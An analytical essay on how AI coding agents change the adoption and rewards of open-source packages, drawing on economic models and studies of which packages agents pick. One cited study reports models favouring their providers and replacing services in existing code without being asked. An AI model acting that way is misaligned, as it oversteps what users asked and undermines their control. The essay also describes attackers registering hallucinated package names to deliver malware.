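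Koren's team ran experiments with six coding models, in which often-recommended packages gained downloads without a matching gain in engagement. Only Learner's one-sentence summary of these experiments is available, and it doesn't include the names of the models or packages, the prompts, a comparison group or effect sizes.

If the summary is accurate, the work tests the premise more directly than the evidence from Tailwind or Stack Overflow can, because it connects what models recommend with what maintainers receive. The strength of its evidence depends on the missing details, especially the comparison group. Models probably recommend packages that are already popular and growing, and those packages would have gained downloads anyway. To isolate the effect of the recommendations, the team would need to compare these packages with others that had been growing just as fast but that the models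 seldom recommended.

How the team measured engagement matters nearly as much. If it counted Stack Overflow questions, it would have found a decline for almost any package. Bug reports from identifiable people or visits to the documentation would be far more convincing. If the extra downloads came from agents reinstalling the same packages for the same programmers, there was no reason to expect more engagement.

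### Python packages with Copilot and R packages without it

*Generative AI and Market Structure in Open-Source Software* (Batikas, 2026) has a proper comparison group, but it covers an older kind of AI. It uses the spread of GitHub Copilot, which at the time completed code as a programmer typed. During October 2021, the number of people with access rose from under 5,000 to about 100,000. Copilot fully supported Python but not R, a language popular among statisticians. Batikas followed 1,351 packages that exist for both languages over 36 months to see whether the Python versions pulled ahead of the R versions.

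Downloads of the Python packages rose by 10.3 percent relative to R, while forks rose by 2.6 percent. A fork is a personal copy of a project on GitHub, which people make to study the code, alter it or prepare a contribution, so forks are a rough sign of attention. If the extra downloads had brought forks at the usual rate, forks would also have risen by about 10 percent, roughly four times the actual increase.

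This supports a weaker premise than the one in the model. The added use brought some attention, though less than use normally does, and total attention did not fall. But Copilot in 2021 was a mild case, because programmers still wrote their programs themselves, usually knew which packages were in them, and had good reason to open the manual. Use through an agent that does the whole job could bring much less attention.

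The results also differ by how established a package was. Batikas sorted the packages into four equal groups by how many other packages depended on them before Copilot spread.

| Packages, by how many others depended on them | Change in downloads | Change in forks |
|---|---|---|
| Fewest | not significant | not significant |
| Second group | +8.7% | not significant |
| Third group | +29.0% | +2.8% |
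| Most | +8.8% | +5.4% |

In the second and third groups, use grew with little or no added attention. Attention kept pace with use best in the top group, whose packages were already widely used. None of the packages studied was new, since each had a record from before Copilot spread. Still, the pattern gives no reason to expect attention to keep pace better for small packages than for large ones.

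### What a young project needs from its first users

A new package's author has tried it only on her own computer, with her own data, so the first strangers to use it find faults she could not have found. The maintainers of an old package with thousands of users can lose most of their bug reports and still hear about every serious fault, but she can't. Suppose every direct user runs into the same fault and each has a one in twenty chance of reporting it. With 40 direct users, she has an 87 percent chance of hearing about it. If 28 of the 40 work through agents and never report anything, her chance falls to 46 percent.

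An agent that runs into a fault may work around it in the user's own program without the package's author learning of it, but it can also report the fault or propose a repair. Malo and colleagues cite research by Watanabe and co-authors in which maintainers accepted many changes that people had made with an agent's help. An author can also use an agent to look for faults before the package has any users. Stenberg, who has received more bad AI reports than most, told Learner that the tools are "much better at finding the problems" than at fixing them. But an agent cannot easily find out whether many users want the package for a purpose its author never considered.

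The loss of contributors is harder to judge. Traditionally, a newcomer to a project fixed something small, learned how the code worked, and after a few years might be trusted to help run the project. Learner points out that someone who only uses an AI tool to change the code learns nothing about it, so accepting the change brings the project no closer to having a second maintainer. Steve Ruiz, who created the digital whiteboard tldraw, closed his project to outside contributions in January 2026, reasoning that he hardly needs other people to write code if writing it is the easy part. An author starting alone might be able to manage without help for longer, but she will still have nobody to hand the project to when she tires of it.

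Projects lose little when some contributions stop. Guido van Rossum, who created the Python language, told Learner that prominent projects always attracted people who ran a spellchecker over the documentation and submitted the result. He suspects that many who now submit low-effort AI changes want to put "Python contributor" on their CVs. If employers stop believing such claims, that hurts people who contribute to other people's projects more than people who launch their own.

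Many of the maintainers Learner interviewed found coding tools useful for parts of the job, such as finding their way around a large body of code. Karen Sandler, who directs the Software Freedom Conservancy, a charity that supports free software, thinks that developers who refuse the tools may fall behind companies that use them. She also likes the prospect that anybody could modify the software they rely on. Petabridge cites a commercially licensed infrastructure product whose use is growing by more than 35 percent a year, the same rate as before AI coding tools existed, so AI has apparently neither helped nor hurt it. Most of the reported gains are in getting work done, and an author who saves a day a week on maintenance may still have no idea who uses her package.

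How much a project helps its developer's reputation depends a good deal on the kind of project. Learner's river tool, which helped him get his job, has had more views than all his Financial Times stories combined, but people visit it directly rather than through an agent. The developer of a package four layers down in someone else's program was nearly invisible even before AI. Koren and colleagues acknowledge that AI could produce winners and losers among different kinds of package. Those with the most to lose are probably developers between these two cases, whose packages programmers used to choose by name, read about and recommend to colleagues.

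Lost attention most plainly affects the decision to start something when it means lost customers. Josh Comeau, who teaches web development in Montreal, sells courses rather than packages, but like a developer in the model, he must decide whether to do the work before he knows how many people it will attract. The course he released in 2026 drew a third as many enrolments as his earlier launches. A fourth course would take about two years to make. He told Learner that current sales would still justify the work if he could be sure they had stopped falling.

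## What the model implies for a single new project

Comeau can't tell whether his sales have stopped falling, and in the model, the author of a new package has much the same difficulty with her reward. It drops by 70 percent when users move to agents. It later recovers and ends slightly higher than before, but only because most of the packages she would have competed with no longer exist.

Koren and colleagues give their results as totals for all projects. To apply them to one launch, take a project of fixed quality that would have had 40 users before AI. Suppose it is twice as good as the weakest package that anyone publishes, which puts it in the top eighth of published packages. The weakest package then has 14 users, who bring its developer just enough reward to justify publishing it. Any project therefore needs at least 14 direct users to be worth publishing.

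### From 40 users to 144

Two formulas do most of the work. If q₀ is the sharing cutoff and m is the number of projects that developers build, then with the paper's values

reward = τ × (q / q₀)^1.5

q₀ = (2τm / π)^(1/3)

A project at the cutoff earns τ, the cost of sharing it, and better projects earn more. The cutoff rises when developers build more projects or when π, the reward from each user, is smaller.

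The table's figures are derived from the paper's equations with v = 0.7 and the other values unchanged. Koren and colleagues do not follow a single project, and they solve the model only for cases (a) and (d). Cases (b) and (c) come from holding part of the model fixed. Cases (b), (c) and (d) start from the situation before AI, not from (a). All figures except those in the two columns that count users are relative to a pre-AI level of 100.

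| | Projects built | Packages published | Sharing cutoff | The project's users | Direct users | The project's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 100 | 100 | 100 | 40 | 40 | 100 |
| (a) Only developers use agents | 116 | 100 | 105 | 37 | 37 | 93 |
| (b) Users switch, nothing else adjusts | 100 | 100 | 100 | 40 | 12 | 30 |
| (c) Publishing adjusts | 100 | 30 | 149 | 73 | 22 | 55 |
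| (d) Building adjusts too | 26 | 30 | 95 | 144 | 43 | 108 |

When only developers use agents, the project loses three of its 40 users (7 percent) to stronger rivals because of crowding. That loss is mild, and the project's author also saves 14 percent on building it.

Crowding would be worse if agents also made publishing easier. Suppose the sharing cost halved, which in the model doubles the number of published packages. The project would have 25 users instead of 37. Its author might still be better off despite the smaller audience, because her own sharing cost would also halve.

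In (b), 28 of the project's 40 users switch to agents. The author still has 40 users but hears from only 12, too few to justify publishing. At this point, 91 percent of published packages no longer earn back their sharing cost.

These packages don't all need to disappear, however. As the weakest ones do, their users move to the packages that remain, and some of those become worthwhile to publish again. In (c), this process stops once 70 percent of packages are gone. Those packages had 45 percent of all users, so each surviving package ends up with 83 percent more users than before. The project now has 73 users, 22 of whom deal with it directly. Its reward is 55 percent of what it used to be, which is enough to make publishing worthwhile again.

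Users have lost nothing by this stage. They have 70 percent fewer packages, but the average quality of those that remain is 49 percent higher, and agents make each one 49 percent more useful. These changes happen to cancel exactly with the paper's values. The entire 36 percent long-run loss of user welfare comes from the next step, when developers respond by building less.

In (c), the average new project earns back only 30 percent of what it costs to build, so developers stop starting new ones until there are far fewer packages. The step from (b) to (c) removed only weak packages, but the step from (c) to (d) also keeps good ones from being built. At every level of quality above the old cutoff, there are 74 percent fewer packages than before AI. This is why the project gains so much from the step to (d), where it ends up with 144 users. Of these, 43 are direct users, three more than it started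 with.

In the long run, the model therefore predicts fewer projects, but no drop in users for each one that remains. An author who launches a project then has slightly more users who deal with it directly, and a hundred more whom she never hears from. But the project costs her 16 percent more to build, because there are fewer packages to build on.

### Why the survivor's reward hardly changes

Free entry explains the recovery, because in the long run it makes the rewards of published projects match what projects cost. Combining the two formulas above with that condition gives

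reward = q^1.5 × √(τΦ)

where Φ is the cost of building a project. The reward per user has dropped out. If users bring less, fewer developers compete for them, and a project of a given quality earns about what it did before. Only costs still matter, and a 16 percent rise in the building cost raises the project's reward by 8 percent.

Other parameter values change the size of this effect but not its direction. If 90 percent of users work through agents, the reward ends at 115 percent of its old level. If v is 0.7 and existing software has a weight of two thirds in making new software instead of one third, the reward ends at 119 percent.

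Surviving projects would still do well in the long run if agents wrote some code themselves instead of choosing a package. The model gives every user a package, so it leaves out users of a vanished package who don't move to another one. Losing these users would eventually reduce the number of survivors, but not their rewards. If a quarter of all users stopped using packages, the number of published packages would fall to about 22 percent of its old level instead of 30 percent, and the project's reward would end at 112 percent.

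The result depends on developers leaving when their projects are no longer worth the effort. The formula is a poor fit for people who publish for pleasure, because they would keep building however little attention they got. They would therefore keep taking users from an author who needs the reward, and her reward could stay well below its old level permanently.

### Does the sharing cutoff rise or fall?

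Koren and colleagues' long-run theorem implies that AI-mediated use lowers the quality threshold for sharing a package. This is because the theorem shows the average quality of published packages declining, and in the model that average is always 1.59 times the threshold. In their introduction, however, they write that AI-mediated use "raises the quality threshold for sharing" in the long run while average quality falls, which the model does not allow.

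The introduction's statement is correct for (c). If the number of built projects stays the same and the reward per user falls to 30 percent of its old level, a project has to be 49 percent better than before to be worth publishing. But the number of built projects then falls by 74 percent, which alone would lower this cutoff by 36 percent. Multiplying the two effects (1.49 × 0.64) gives 0.95, the 5 percent fall in (d).

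The long-run fall in the cutoff is small, and it can turn into a rise. If half of the reward comes from sources that don't depend on how people use a package, such as salaries, the cutoff ends about 1 percent above its old level and the fixed project's reward ends about 2 percent below its own. So the introduction's claim could be right under other assumptions about how maintainers earn their return, but not under the one Koren and colleagues use for their main result.

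In the model, the quality a new project needs rises considerably for a time, then settles close to its earlier level. A developer wondering whether her project is good enough to publish will expect a permanent rise if she reads only the introduction.

Someone who hasn't started a project doesn't know how good it will be, so she needs the odds that it will be worth publishing. Koren and colleagues count 13.4 million JavaScript repositories (project folders on GitHub) in one database and 840,419 published npm packages in another. If those figures stand for projects built and packages published before AI, about 6 percent of projects were worth publishing. Under the model's formulas, the share falls to 5 percent while only developers use agents, is 2 percent when publishing has adjusted but building has not, and reaches 7 percent in the long run. The 6 percent figure is rough because many repositories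 are homework or private experiments that nobody meant to publish.

### Launching before the rivals have gone

The model does not specify when each of the four cases would apply or how long the adjustment takes. For a single launch, the length of the adjustment may matter more than anything else in the table, because the project's reward is about half its old level in (c) and above that level in (d).

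Existing software doesn't disappear when it stops rewarding its developers. Learner describes a neglected package as dying "a slow death", and cURL, first released in 1996, is still in use. If, for illustration, a tenth of existing projects fell out of use each year, regardless of quality, and nobody started new ones, the number of projects would take about 13 years to fall to the long-run level. The fixed project's reward would be only 71 percent of its old level after five years and would take about 11 years to recover fully.

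A patient author might launch early anyway, expecting competitors to give up first, though they may expect the same of her. This strategy suits a company with other income better than a person working in the evenings.

The model leaves out an advantage that established packages have over new ones. In the model, every project bears the full sharing cost. But a package released five years ago already has its packaging and most of its documentation, so its maintainer only has to decide whether the reward covers the upkeep. If upkeep is half of the sharing cost, an old package needs seven direct users to be worth maintaining, while a new one of the same quality needs 14 to be worth launching. In (b), each would have 12, so the old package would be maintained but the new one would not be launched.

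That also slows everyone's recovery. If upkeep is half of the sharing cost, 60 percent of existing packages would remain after publishing adjusts, instead of 30 percent. The new project would then earn 39 percent of the pre-AI reward instead of 55 percent. Although it would have ranked in the top eighth before AI, it would get only 15 to 16 direct users, barely enough to make publishing worthwhile. These results hold even if neither people nor agents prefer old packages.

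### What the model omits about newcomers

Projects in the model have no age, so it doesn't show a project growing from three users in its first month to thousands in its tenth year. It also has no incumbents in any useful sense, because a new package takes users from existing ones in proportion to its quality, and nobody stays with an old package to avoid rewriting part of a program.

Users in the model also know the quality of every published package and how well it suits them. The programmer with the online shop would already know whether a database package released that morning was better for her purposes than the one her colleagues use. In practice, she learns this by trying packages or listening to people who have.

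In the model, the author has the same unlikely foresight. She can predict how many users she will have before she publishes, so she never publishes a failure. Real authors often publish to find out how many people will use their project.

As a result, the model contains almost no unsuccessful packages. Even the weakest published package has half as many users as the average one. On npm, by contrast, Koren and colleagues report that only 392,828 projects have ever served as a dependency of another project, fewer than half the number of published packages. Some of the rest have users whose programs are private, but many probably have no users. The model therefore leaves out the most likely way for a new project to fail, which is to attract no users.

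The model also leaves out most network effects, which could work through answered questions, tutorials, add-ons or visibility. Shen and Sood, who bought stars for new packages, also manipulated the download counts of Python packages in a second experiment and detected no effect on later downloads. This is evidence against one kind of network effect, in which people follow a displayed number, and is discouraging for anyone hoping to buy visibility, but the experiment didn't test the other kinds.

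These omissions don't all bias the model in the same direction. If early users attract later ones, losing some of them at the start hurts a new project more than the model implies. If programmers find it hard to judge new packages, an agent that reads the code and tries it out could help a good new package that people would have overlooked.

### An illustration: adding incumbent bias

The model can show what incumbent bias would do, but the size of the bias is an assumption entered by hand rather than a measurement.

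Suppose that agents choose the packages for the 70 percent of users who work through them, and that they give a newcomer a tenth of the weight they give an equally good incumbent. Direct users, the other 30 percent, choose on quality and fit as before. The newcomer then gets

0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.37

or 37 percent of the users it would otherwise have. In the long-run case, the project with 144 users would have 53 if it were new: the same 43 direct users, and ten who come through agents instead of 101.

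If agents give a new package a tenth of the weight they give the incumbent, it would have to be 4.6 times as good for them to choose the two equally often, because a package's share of users rises with quality to the power 1.5. Only about one in a hundred published packages is at least 4.6 times as good as the weakest. The favoured package need not be famous. Learner's article compares AI coding tools to a sandwich machine that strongly prefers the tomatoes of one small farmer in France, who soon has more customers than he can handle.

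But losing 91 AI-mediated users doesn't change the newcomer's reward, because in the model they bring her nothing. She would launch in the same circumstances as before. Even if agents never installed her package, she would still have her 43 direct users and her full reward.

This follows from the assumption about rewards, which few package authors would say describes them. A company that wants other firms to build on its package has lost almost two thirds of its installations. If AI companies paid maintainers according to use, losing users would also reduce maintainers' income. And if direct users find packages by seeing them in other people's programs, a new package that agents don't choose would eventually lose some of its 43 direct users as well.

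## How coding agents choose packages, and whether they pass over newcomers

The tenfold handicap in that illustration could arise in two ways. An agent might compare a new database package with an old one and rate the new one lower. Or it might treat them alike when it has information about both, but come across the new one in only one task in ten. The new package gets the same number of installations either way, but its author can do more about an agent that hasn't found it than about one that has found it and prefers another.

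### How a package gets into a program

Suppose the programmer with the online shop asks an agent to add a database without specifying which one. The agent's language model learned from a very large amount of public code which package names tend to appear with which tasks. Without other information, it writes a name that often appeared in programs like hers. A package with few users has few examples in the training data, so a newcomer is at a disadvantage here even if it is excellent.

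Every model also has a training cutoff, which is the newest date in its training data. The model cannot recall packages published later from memory. Amplifying's *What Fable Actually Chooses*, a follow-up to Ong and Vikati's test, tested Anthropic's Fable 5 in June 2026, about five months after that model's cutoff. A package published in February could not have been in its training data. One published just before the cutoff would have barely appeared there, because few people had written any code with it yet.

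The cutoff's effect is clear in version numbers. Sharma, Reyes and Monperrus (2026), in *YUL*, gave two current agents 60 tasks that described a feature without naming a package. When the agents used the expected package, Claude Opus 5.5 asked for an outdated version in 29 percent of runs and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in 39 percent. Both did so in all 30 of their runs with GitHub Actions, a service for automating checks on code. GitHub Actions has no install command, and the agents wrote version 4 of one component from memory when version 7 was current.

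On npm and PyPI, neither agent ever requested an outdated version, mostly because the install commands there fetch the latest release. But the agent has to name the package it wants. A command to install React, a popular package for building web pages, fetches the newest React without listing any alternatives. Registries therefore correct a model's outdated knowledge only for packages it can already name.

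The agent also looks at what the project already contains. If the shop has a database package, the agent will normally use it. *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Twist and Zhang, 2025) examined 26,760 sets of changes that five coding agents proposed to projects on GitHub. Almost 30 percent of them imported a library, but only 1.3 percent added a new dependency. Reusing installed packages shuts out any package the project doesn't already have, even a famous one, but it still favours incumbents because more projects have them. Twist and Zhang believe that human programmers add packages more readily, but they have no comparable figure for humans.

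An installed package can still be replaced. *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?* (2026) describes a study by Zhang and co-authors in which models favoured particular cloud providers and sometimes replaced a service in existing code without being asked.

Many teams keep a file of standing instructions for their agents, which can include a list of approved packages that excludes newcomers. But if the programmer names a package herself, its age hardly matters. *The Impact of Configuring Agentic AI Coding Tools on Build-vs-Buy Decisions* (2026) describes a planned experiment to measure how much lists of approved or banned packages change what agents pick. Both lists will come from the five most downloaded packages for each job, so the results will cover only choices among established packages.

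Templates and frameworks have a similar but less noticeable effect. In Ong and Vikati's test, Claude Opus 4.6 always chose Tailwind when it styled a project built on Next.js, a web framework with built-in support for Tailwind. In a React project without that support, it chose Tailwind 27 percent of the time. A new package is at a disadvantage until a widely used template includes it.

An agent that searches the web or a registry can find a package published yesterday, but new packages remain at a disadvantage because people have written much more about older ones. The agent may also search only for package names it already has. Opus 5.5 consulted Maven Central, the main registry for Java, in 24 of 30 runs and DeepSeek in 14, but mostly to find the current version of a package they had already chosen. DeepSeek once saw that the latest release of a database connector was 26.7.0 but chose 9.7.0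 "for predictability".

A new package can compete with an established one on nearly equal terms if the agent has its documentation and reads it. *Can Agents Design Libraries for Agents?* (2026) told models to use a particular library and recorded what they did. At low effort, GPT-5.6 Luna read two of the library's files and passed 51 percent of the tasks. At high effort, it read 15 files and passed 85 percent. With a very short prompt, it never opened the library in 24 percent of trials. An agent that skips the documentation can often rely on what it remembers about a well-known package, but it has to guess how a new one works.

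Finally, the agent runs the program to see whether it works. The test itself doesn't favor older packages, but the agent usually tests only the package it has already picked, rather than building the same feature twice to compare two packages. If it guesses a new package's commands wrongly, the error can also look like a fault in the package.

Gu, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *The Matthew Effect of AI Programming Assistants*, found that AI succeeded more often with mainstream programming languages and frameworks than with niche ones. They tested models on 3,011 programming puzzles in nine languages and on larger tasks, such as building a ticket-booking site. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so the size of the gap is probably out of date. Because the prompts specified the language or framework, the study measured how well models used a technology, not which one they would pick. *Do LLMs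 Favor Their Providers?* nevertheless cites Gu and co-authors for the claim that models overlook less popular libraries that would work just as well.

### Popular, better or merely old

Popular packages are often good, so an agent's choice of one can be evidence of incumbent bias only when a newer package would have done the job at least as well. Even then, the choice doesn't show that the agent picked the package because it is old, since the agent may have had no information about the newer one.

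The best-known evidence comes from *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages* (Twist, Harman and colleagues, 2025), first circulated as *LLMs Love Python*. The researchers asked eight models, including GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to write Python code without telling them which libraries to use. The models could not search or run anything. Twist and colleagues compared the library the models used most in each of four kinds of work with rivals that were gaining GitHub stars faster. The years in the table come from the paper.

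| Kind of work | Most used | Faster-growing rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Computation | pandas (2010), 58% of tasks | Polars (2020), none |
| Charts | Matplotlib (2011), 57% of tasks | Plotly (2013), one task |
| Web server | Flask (2010), 88% of responses | FastAPI (2018), 9% |
| Distributed computing | Dask (2015), 52% of responses | Ray (2016), 16%; Celery (2009), 0.4% |

Twist and colleagues conclude that models prefer older, well-established libraries. The computation and web server rows fit this, but the last row doesn't. Celery is six years older than Dask and has more stars, yet the models almost never used it. Plotly is only two years younger than Matplotlib, so age is unlikely to explain much of the gap in how often the models used them.

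A library that is gaining stars quickly isn't necessarily better for the task, and Twist and colleagues treat stars as a rough sign of momentum, not quality. Many of the tasks were short exercises for which pandas may have worked as well as Polars. If so, the choice made little difference to the user, though it still mattered to Polars' developers.

Their results for NumPy, a library for numerical work, come closer to showing a real bias. The reference solutions to 305 tasks did not use NumPy, but the models used it in at least some of their answers to 192 of them. The models were adding a famous package where a solution without it existed. (The prompt told them to use some external library, which may have encouraged this, though the researchers found similar preferences with other wordings.)

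They also thought the models' range of libraries was narrow, but the count doesn't show that the models were unusually conservative. Each model used between 32 and 39 different libraries across 525 tasks, a small share of the thousands of Python libraries with substantial numbers of downloads, but the benchmark's own solutions used only 34.

All eight models are now obsolete, and they differed in how strongly they preferred old libraries. Claude 3.5 Sonnet used FastAPI for 48 percent of its web servers and Flask, an older library, for 39 percent.

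### Newer models often pick newer packages

In February 2026, Ong and Vikati reported a clear shift towards younger tools among three Claude models. One example is the choice between Prisma and Drizzle, two packages that let a JavaScript program work with a database. Drizzle is three years younger. The table shows what each model chose for a new Next.js project. It also covers background jobs, which are tasks a program can do later, such as sending receipts.

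| Job | Package | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working with a database | Prisma (2019) | 79% | 40% | 0% |
| | Drizzle (2022) | 21% | 60% | 100% |
| Background jobs | BullMQ (2019) | 50% | 56% | 40% |
| | Inngest (2022) | 40% | 44% | 50% |

Each percentage is based on at most 15 answers, from five wordings of the question run three times each. The shift in database packages is too large to be chance, but the shift in background jobs could easily be chance.

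Ong and Vikati suggest that newer models had more recent training data. That explanation is doubtful because Amplifying's later report lists the same training cutoff, August 2025, for all three models. The models could differ in how much recent code they saw, or in the later stages of training, when developers reward a model for good answers. Either way, an agent's preference can reverse completely even when the cutoff stays the same.

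Fable 5, whose training data runs to January 2026, chose Drizzle 13 times and Prisma once. Opus 4.8 has the same cutoff but still chose Prisma for some of the same requests. The two models had the same most frequent pick for 80 percent of the 248 prompts that both answered.

Several famous tools did badly. Redux, a long-established package for keeping track of what a web page is displaying, was never the main choice in the February answers, although the models mentioned it 23 times. Fable 5 mentioned the email service SendGrid in 55 percent of its answers about email but never chose it. If agents simply used whatever was most common in their training data, as Hackaday suggested, tools like these should have done much better.

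Amplifying's results are good evidence that recent Claude models don't favour packages for being old, but they don't show how the models treat a new one. Drizzle had been public for about three years when the February models' training data ended, long enough for people to write plenty of code with it and plenty of text about it. A database package released last month has no such record.

The 14 answers show how concentrated an agent's choices can be. In the economists' model, a 13 to 1 split would mean that Drizzle is about 5.5 times as good as Prisma, which is hard to believe. Some of the concentration comes from the test, because all 14 answers were about the same project and a different one might suit Prisma better. But many real projects resemble one another. An agent that rates one package slightly higher may install it in nearly all of them, whereas human programmers would have split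 their choices between the two. Here the concentration helped the younger package, Drizzle, but the next newcomer will have to displace it.

These choices can't depend only on merit, because rewording a question in the February test changed the most common answer in about a quarter of cases, even though the packages were the same. Amplifying found that Kimi K3, GLM-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 5 also choose different tools when the same question is asked in Chinese instead of English. That comparison is harder to interpret, because some services may suit Chinese-speaking users better. Neither finding shows that the changes favour incumbents.

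Practical obstacles also affect what agents choose. About a fifth of the time, Fable 5 wrote its own code instead of choosing an outside tool. In one case it built its own login system because Supabase, a hosted database and login service, required an account and keys that only a person could create. A new package that works as soon as the agent installs it may therefore have an advantage over a famous service that requires registration.

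Amplifying sells tests of this kind to companies that want agents to pick their products, so it has an interest in making agents' choices look important. Many of the tools it counts, such as the payment company Stripe, are also services rather than packages. A researcher could separate the effect of a package's quality from that of its fame by republishing an established package under a new name, with a rewritten manual. Open-source licences generally allow this, and the two packages would be equally good. If agents ignored the copy when working from memory but chose it half the time after reading both manuals, they would be overlooking newcomers because they lacked information. If they still preferred the original after reading both, they would be favouring the incumbent itself.

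### Whether AI users try unfamiliar packages

In real projects, agents use a wide range of packages. Twist and Zhang counted 3,988 different external libraries in the changes they examined. Agents added 2,128 dependencies across 1,119 different packages, so the average package was added fewer than twice. The researchers contrast this range with the narrow choices that earlier studies found in models working without tools.

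A good deal of that variety probably comes from differences among the projects. The changes came from 1,832 code repositories with different purposes and installed packages, so an agent that uses what is already in each one will end up using many libraries. Much of the variety in new dependencies came from a small number of changes that set up whole projects at once. Popular packages also remained very common. React appeared in more than a third of the JavaScript and TypeScript changes that imported any external library.

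The count also doesn't show how old the libraries were. Four thousand different packages could all be ten years old. A much better test of whether agents choose new packages would be to compare the release dates of the packages they added with those of packages people added to similar projects in the same months.

Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2025), in *Who is using AI to code?*, studied people instead of agents. They trained a program to recognise AI-written Python functions, applied it to code that developers published on GitHub between 2019 and 2024, and compared each developer's work in periods of heavier and lighter AI use. When AI wrote about 30 percent of a developer's functions, the typical level in the United States by the end of 2024, the developer tried 2.2 percent more new libraries and 3.5 percent more new combinations of libraries.

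The study distinguishes libraries that are new to the developer from those that are new to the world, which nobody in the data had used before. For example, pandas is new to a developer who tries it for the first time, but it has existed since 2010. Only first uses of the second kind are direct evidence about newcomers. Daniotti and colleagues found that these also became more likely with AI use, though the first person to use a library may often be its author. They conclude that AI extends the "global frontier" of new combinations, but a new combination can consist of two old libraries.

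In the later version published in *Science*, Daniotti et al. (2026) put the increase in new combinations at 2.7 percent. To check that developers weren't simply adding obscure packages that AI had suggested, they repeated the analysis with only the 5,000 most common libraries and got much the same result. This strengthens the evidence that AI helps people work in unfamiliar areas, but it also makes the finding less relevant to new packages, since the increase appears even when the data contain no obscure ones.

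The gains were almost entirely among experienced developers, who may be better at judging unfamiliar packages. Early-career developers used AI more but showed no significant benefit. The data end before coding agents became common, and the researchers say their design isn't ideal for establishing cause and effect. For example, a developer starting a new kind of project might both use more AI and need more new libraries.

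Still, these results count against the idea that AI generally keeps programmers within a small set of familiar packages. But a programmer could be trying more packages than before while her agent overlooks one released last month.

### Why an agent might be right to be wary

Some preference for known packages is sensible because language models sometimes invent plausible package names, an error researchers call package hallucination. An attacker who learns which names a model tends to invent can publish a malicious package under one of them. The next time the model suggests that name, the install command puts the attacker's code on the user's computer.

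Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2025), in *Package Hallucinations*, tested 16 models from 2023 and 2024, which invented 205,474 different package names. About 5 percent of the packages that commercial models named did not exist, compared with about 21 percent for open models. The invented names were often predictable enough to exploit. When the researchers repeated a prompt that had produced an invented name, about 45 percent of those names appeared again every time.

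Two years later, open models invented package names less often, but the rate for commercial models had hardly changed. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, repeated the test in April 2026 on five newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V3.2. Between 3.6 and 5.0 percent of the packages they named did not exist, and all five models invented the same 104 names. The models worked from memory, however, and an agent that checks the registry before installing could avoid most of these mistakes.

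Attackers seem to have exploited few of the names so far. People registered 25 of the 2,282 invented names within about six months. At least one of those packages contained malware, and Churilov did not inspect the contents of most of the others. The models also suggested at least 23 names of malicious packages that registries had already removed.

Spracklen and colleagues point out that checking that a package exists doesn't solve the problem, because the package exists once the attacker has published it. The attacker can also write a convincing manual and set up a realistic project page. A stricter agent might require a package to be several months old, have many downloads, or be a dependency of other projects. Those rules would stop many malicious packages, but also honest newcomers.

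Two packages that do a job equally well are therefore not always equally safe to install. If an agent prefers the older one only as much as the difference in risk justifies, it is giving its user good advice, even though the new package's author loses an installation. Any stronger preference is bias. Amplifying's tests can't distinguish justified caution from bias, and neither could the experiment with a renamed copy unless the agent could confirm that the copy was safe.

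Badly designed checks can also mistake new packages for invented ones. In earlier versions of his study, Churilov counted a package name as invented if it was missing from lists compiled before the test. When he checked 2,464 of these names against the live registries, he found that 161 belonged to packages that already existed when the models named them, although some were only placeholders. An agent that relied on an old list would reject a new package simply because the list was out of date.

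The tool that Sharma and colleagues built, also called YUL, avoids this mistake by checking the live registry whenever an agent adds a dependency. It blocks names that don't exist and old versions of packages that do, so a new package can pass as soon as its author publishes it, whether or not it is malicious. The tool requires the latest version because old releases often have known security holes. Sharma and colleagues cite research in which systems with outdated dependencies were four times as likely to have security problems. An agent that chose packages only for security would tend to pick the newest release of a long-established one.

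Inspecting a package is fairer to newcomers than judging it by its age. After someone registered one of the invented names that Churilov had printed, Churilov downloaded the package and examined it without installing or running it. It contained a short description file and no code. An agent could check a new database package the same way before installing it, and the package could pass without any previous users.

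## The cold start problem and whether early leads grow

An inspection like Churilov's works on a package that nobody has used, but somebody has to find the package first. People who build recommender systems, the software that suggests products to online shoppers, have worked on this "cold-start" problem for more than twenty years. Many of these systems learn only from what people have bought or rated. A new product has no purchases or ratings, so such a system can't suggest it even to people who would like it. Fleder and Hosanagar cite a 2002 paper by Schein and co-authors for the problem in *Blockbuster Culture's Next Rise or Fall* (2008).

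Research on cold start has since grown large. *Cold-Start Recommendation towards the Era of Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2025) reviews 220 papers and distinguishes nine kinds of cold start. The most familiar involve a new user, whose tastes the system doesn't know, and a new item, which nobody has tried. A new package is an example of the second kind. *Cold-Starts in Generative Recommendation* (2026) found that recommenders based on generative AI lost only a moderate amount of accuracy with new users but did much worse with new items.

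Packages also have the cold start problem that Koren had in mind, because early users make a package more useful to later ones. A programmer who knew everything about two packages might choose the older one even if it was slightly worse. Better information about new packages would therefore remove only part of their disadvantage.

### How few projects ever caught on

Launching was already hard before agents, as counts in Koren and colleagues show.

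| | Number | Share of all such repositories |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub repositories | about 125 million | |
| ...that ever received a star | 10.32 million | 8% |
| JavaScript repositories | 13.4 million | |
| ...that ever received a star | 1.28 million | 10% |
| ...published on npm | 840,419 | 6% |
| ...ever a dependency of another project | 392,828 | 3% |

A serious author has better odds than these, but a single dependent project is a minimal measure of adoption, and the package's own author may have written that project.

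In *Social Proof is in the Pudding*, Shen and Sood (2026) followed 622 Python packages that first appeared on PyPI in the same week in late April 2023 and had a public GitHub page. The median package had no stars in early May. By late September, the packages the researchers had not intervened on had a median of 140 downloads, excluding known bots, and an average of about 2,000. Four packages accounted for roughly two thirds of all the downloads.

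Three of those four had a head start. One was Google's official Python package for its Firebase service, and Google had announced Python support at its developer conference that May. Another extended Salt, a well-known tool for managing servers, and a third packaged code that had been on GitHub for years. Shen and Sood could identify no head start for the fourth, a set of image-processing tools with unusually thorough documentation.

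### A loop through public code

Agents could widen these gaps. If an agent uses a popular package in a program and the programmer publishes it, an AI company may later train a new model on that code. The package would then appear even more often in the new model's training data than it did in the old model's, so the new model would pick it more often, and still more public code would use it. Twist and colleagues suspect such a feedback loop and warn that it could make newer tools harder to discover. They tested each model only once, so they could not observe a loop.

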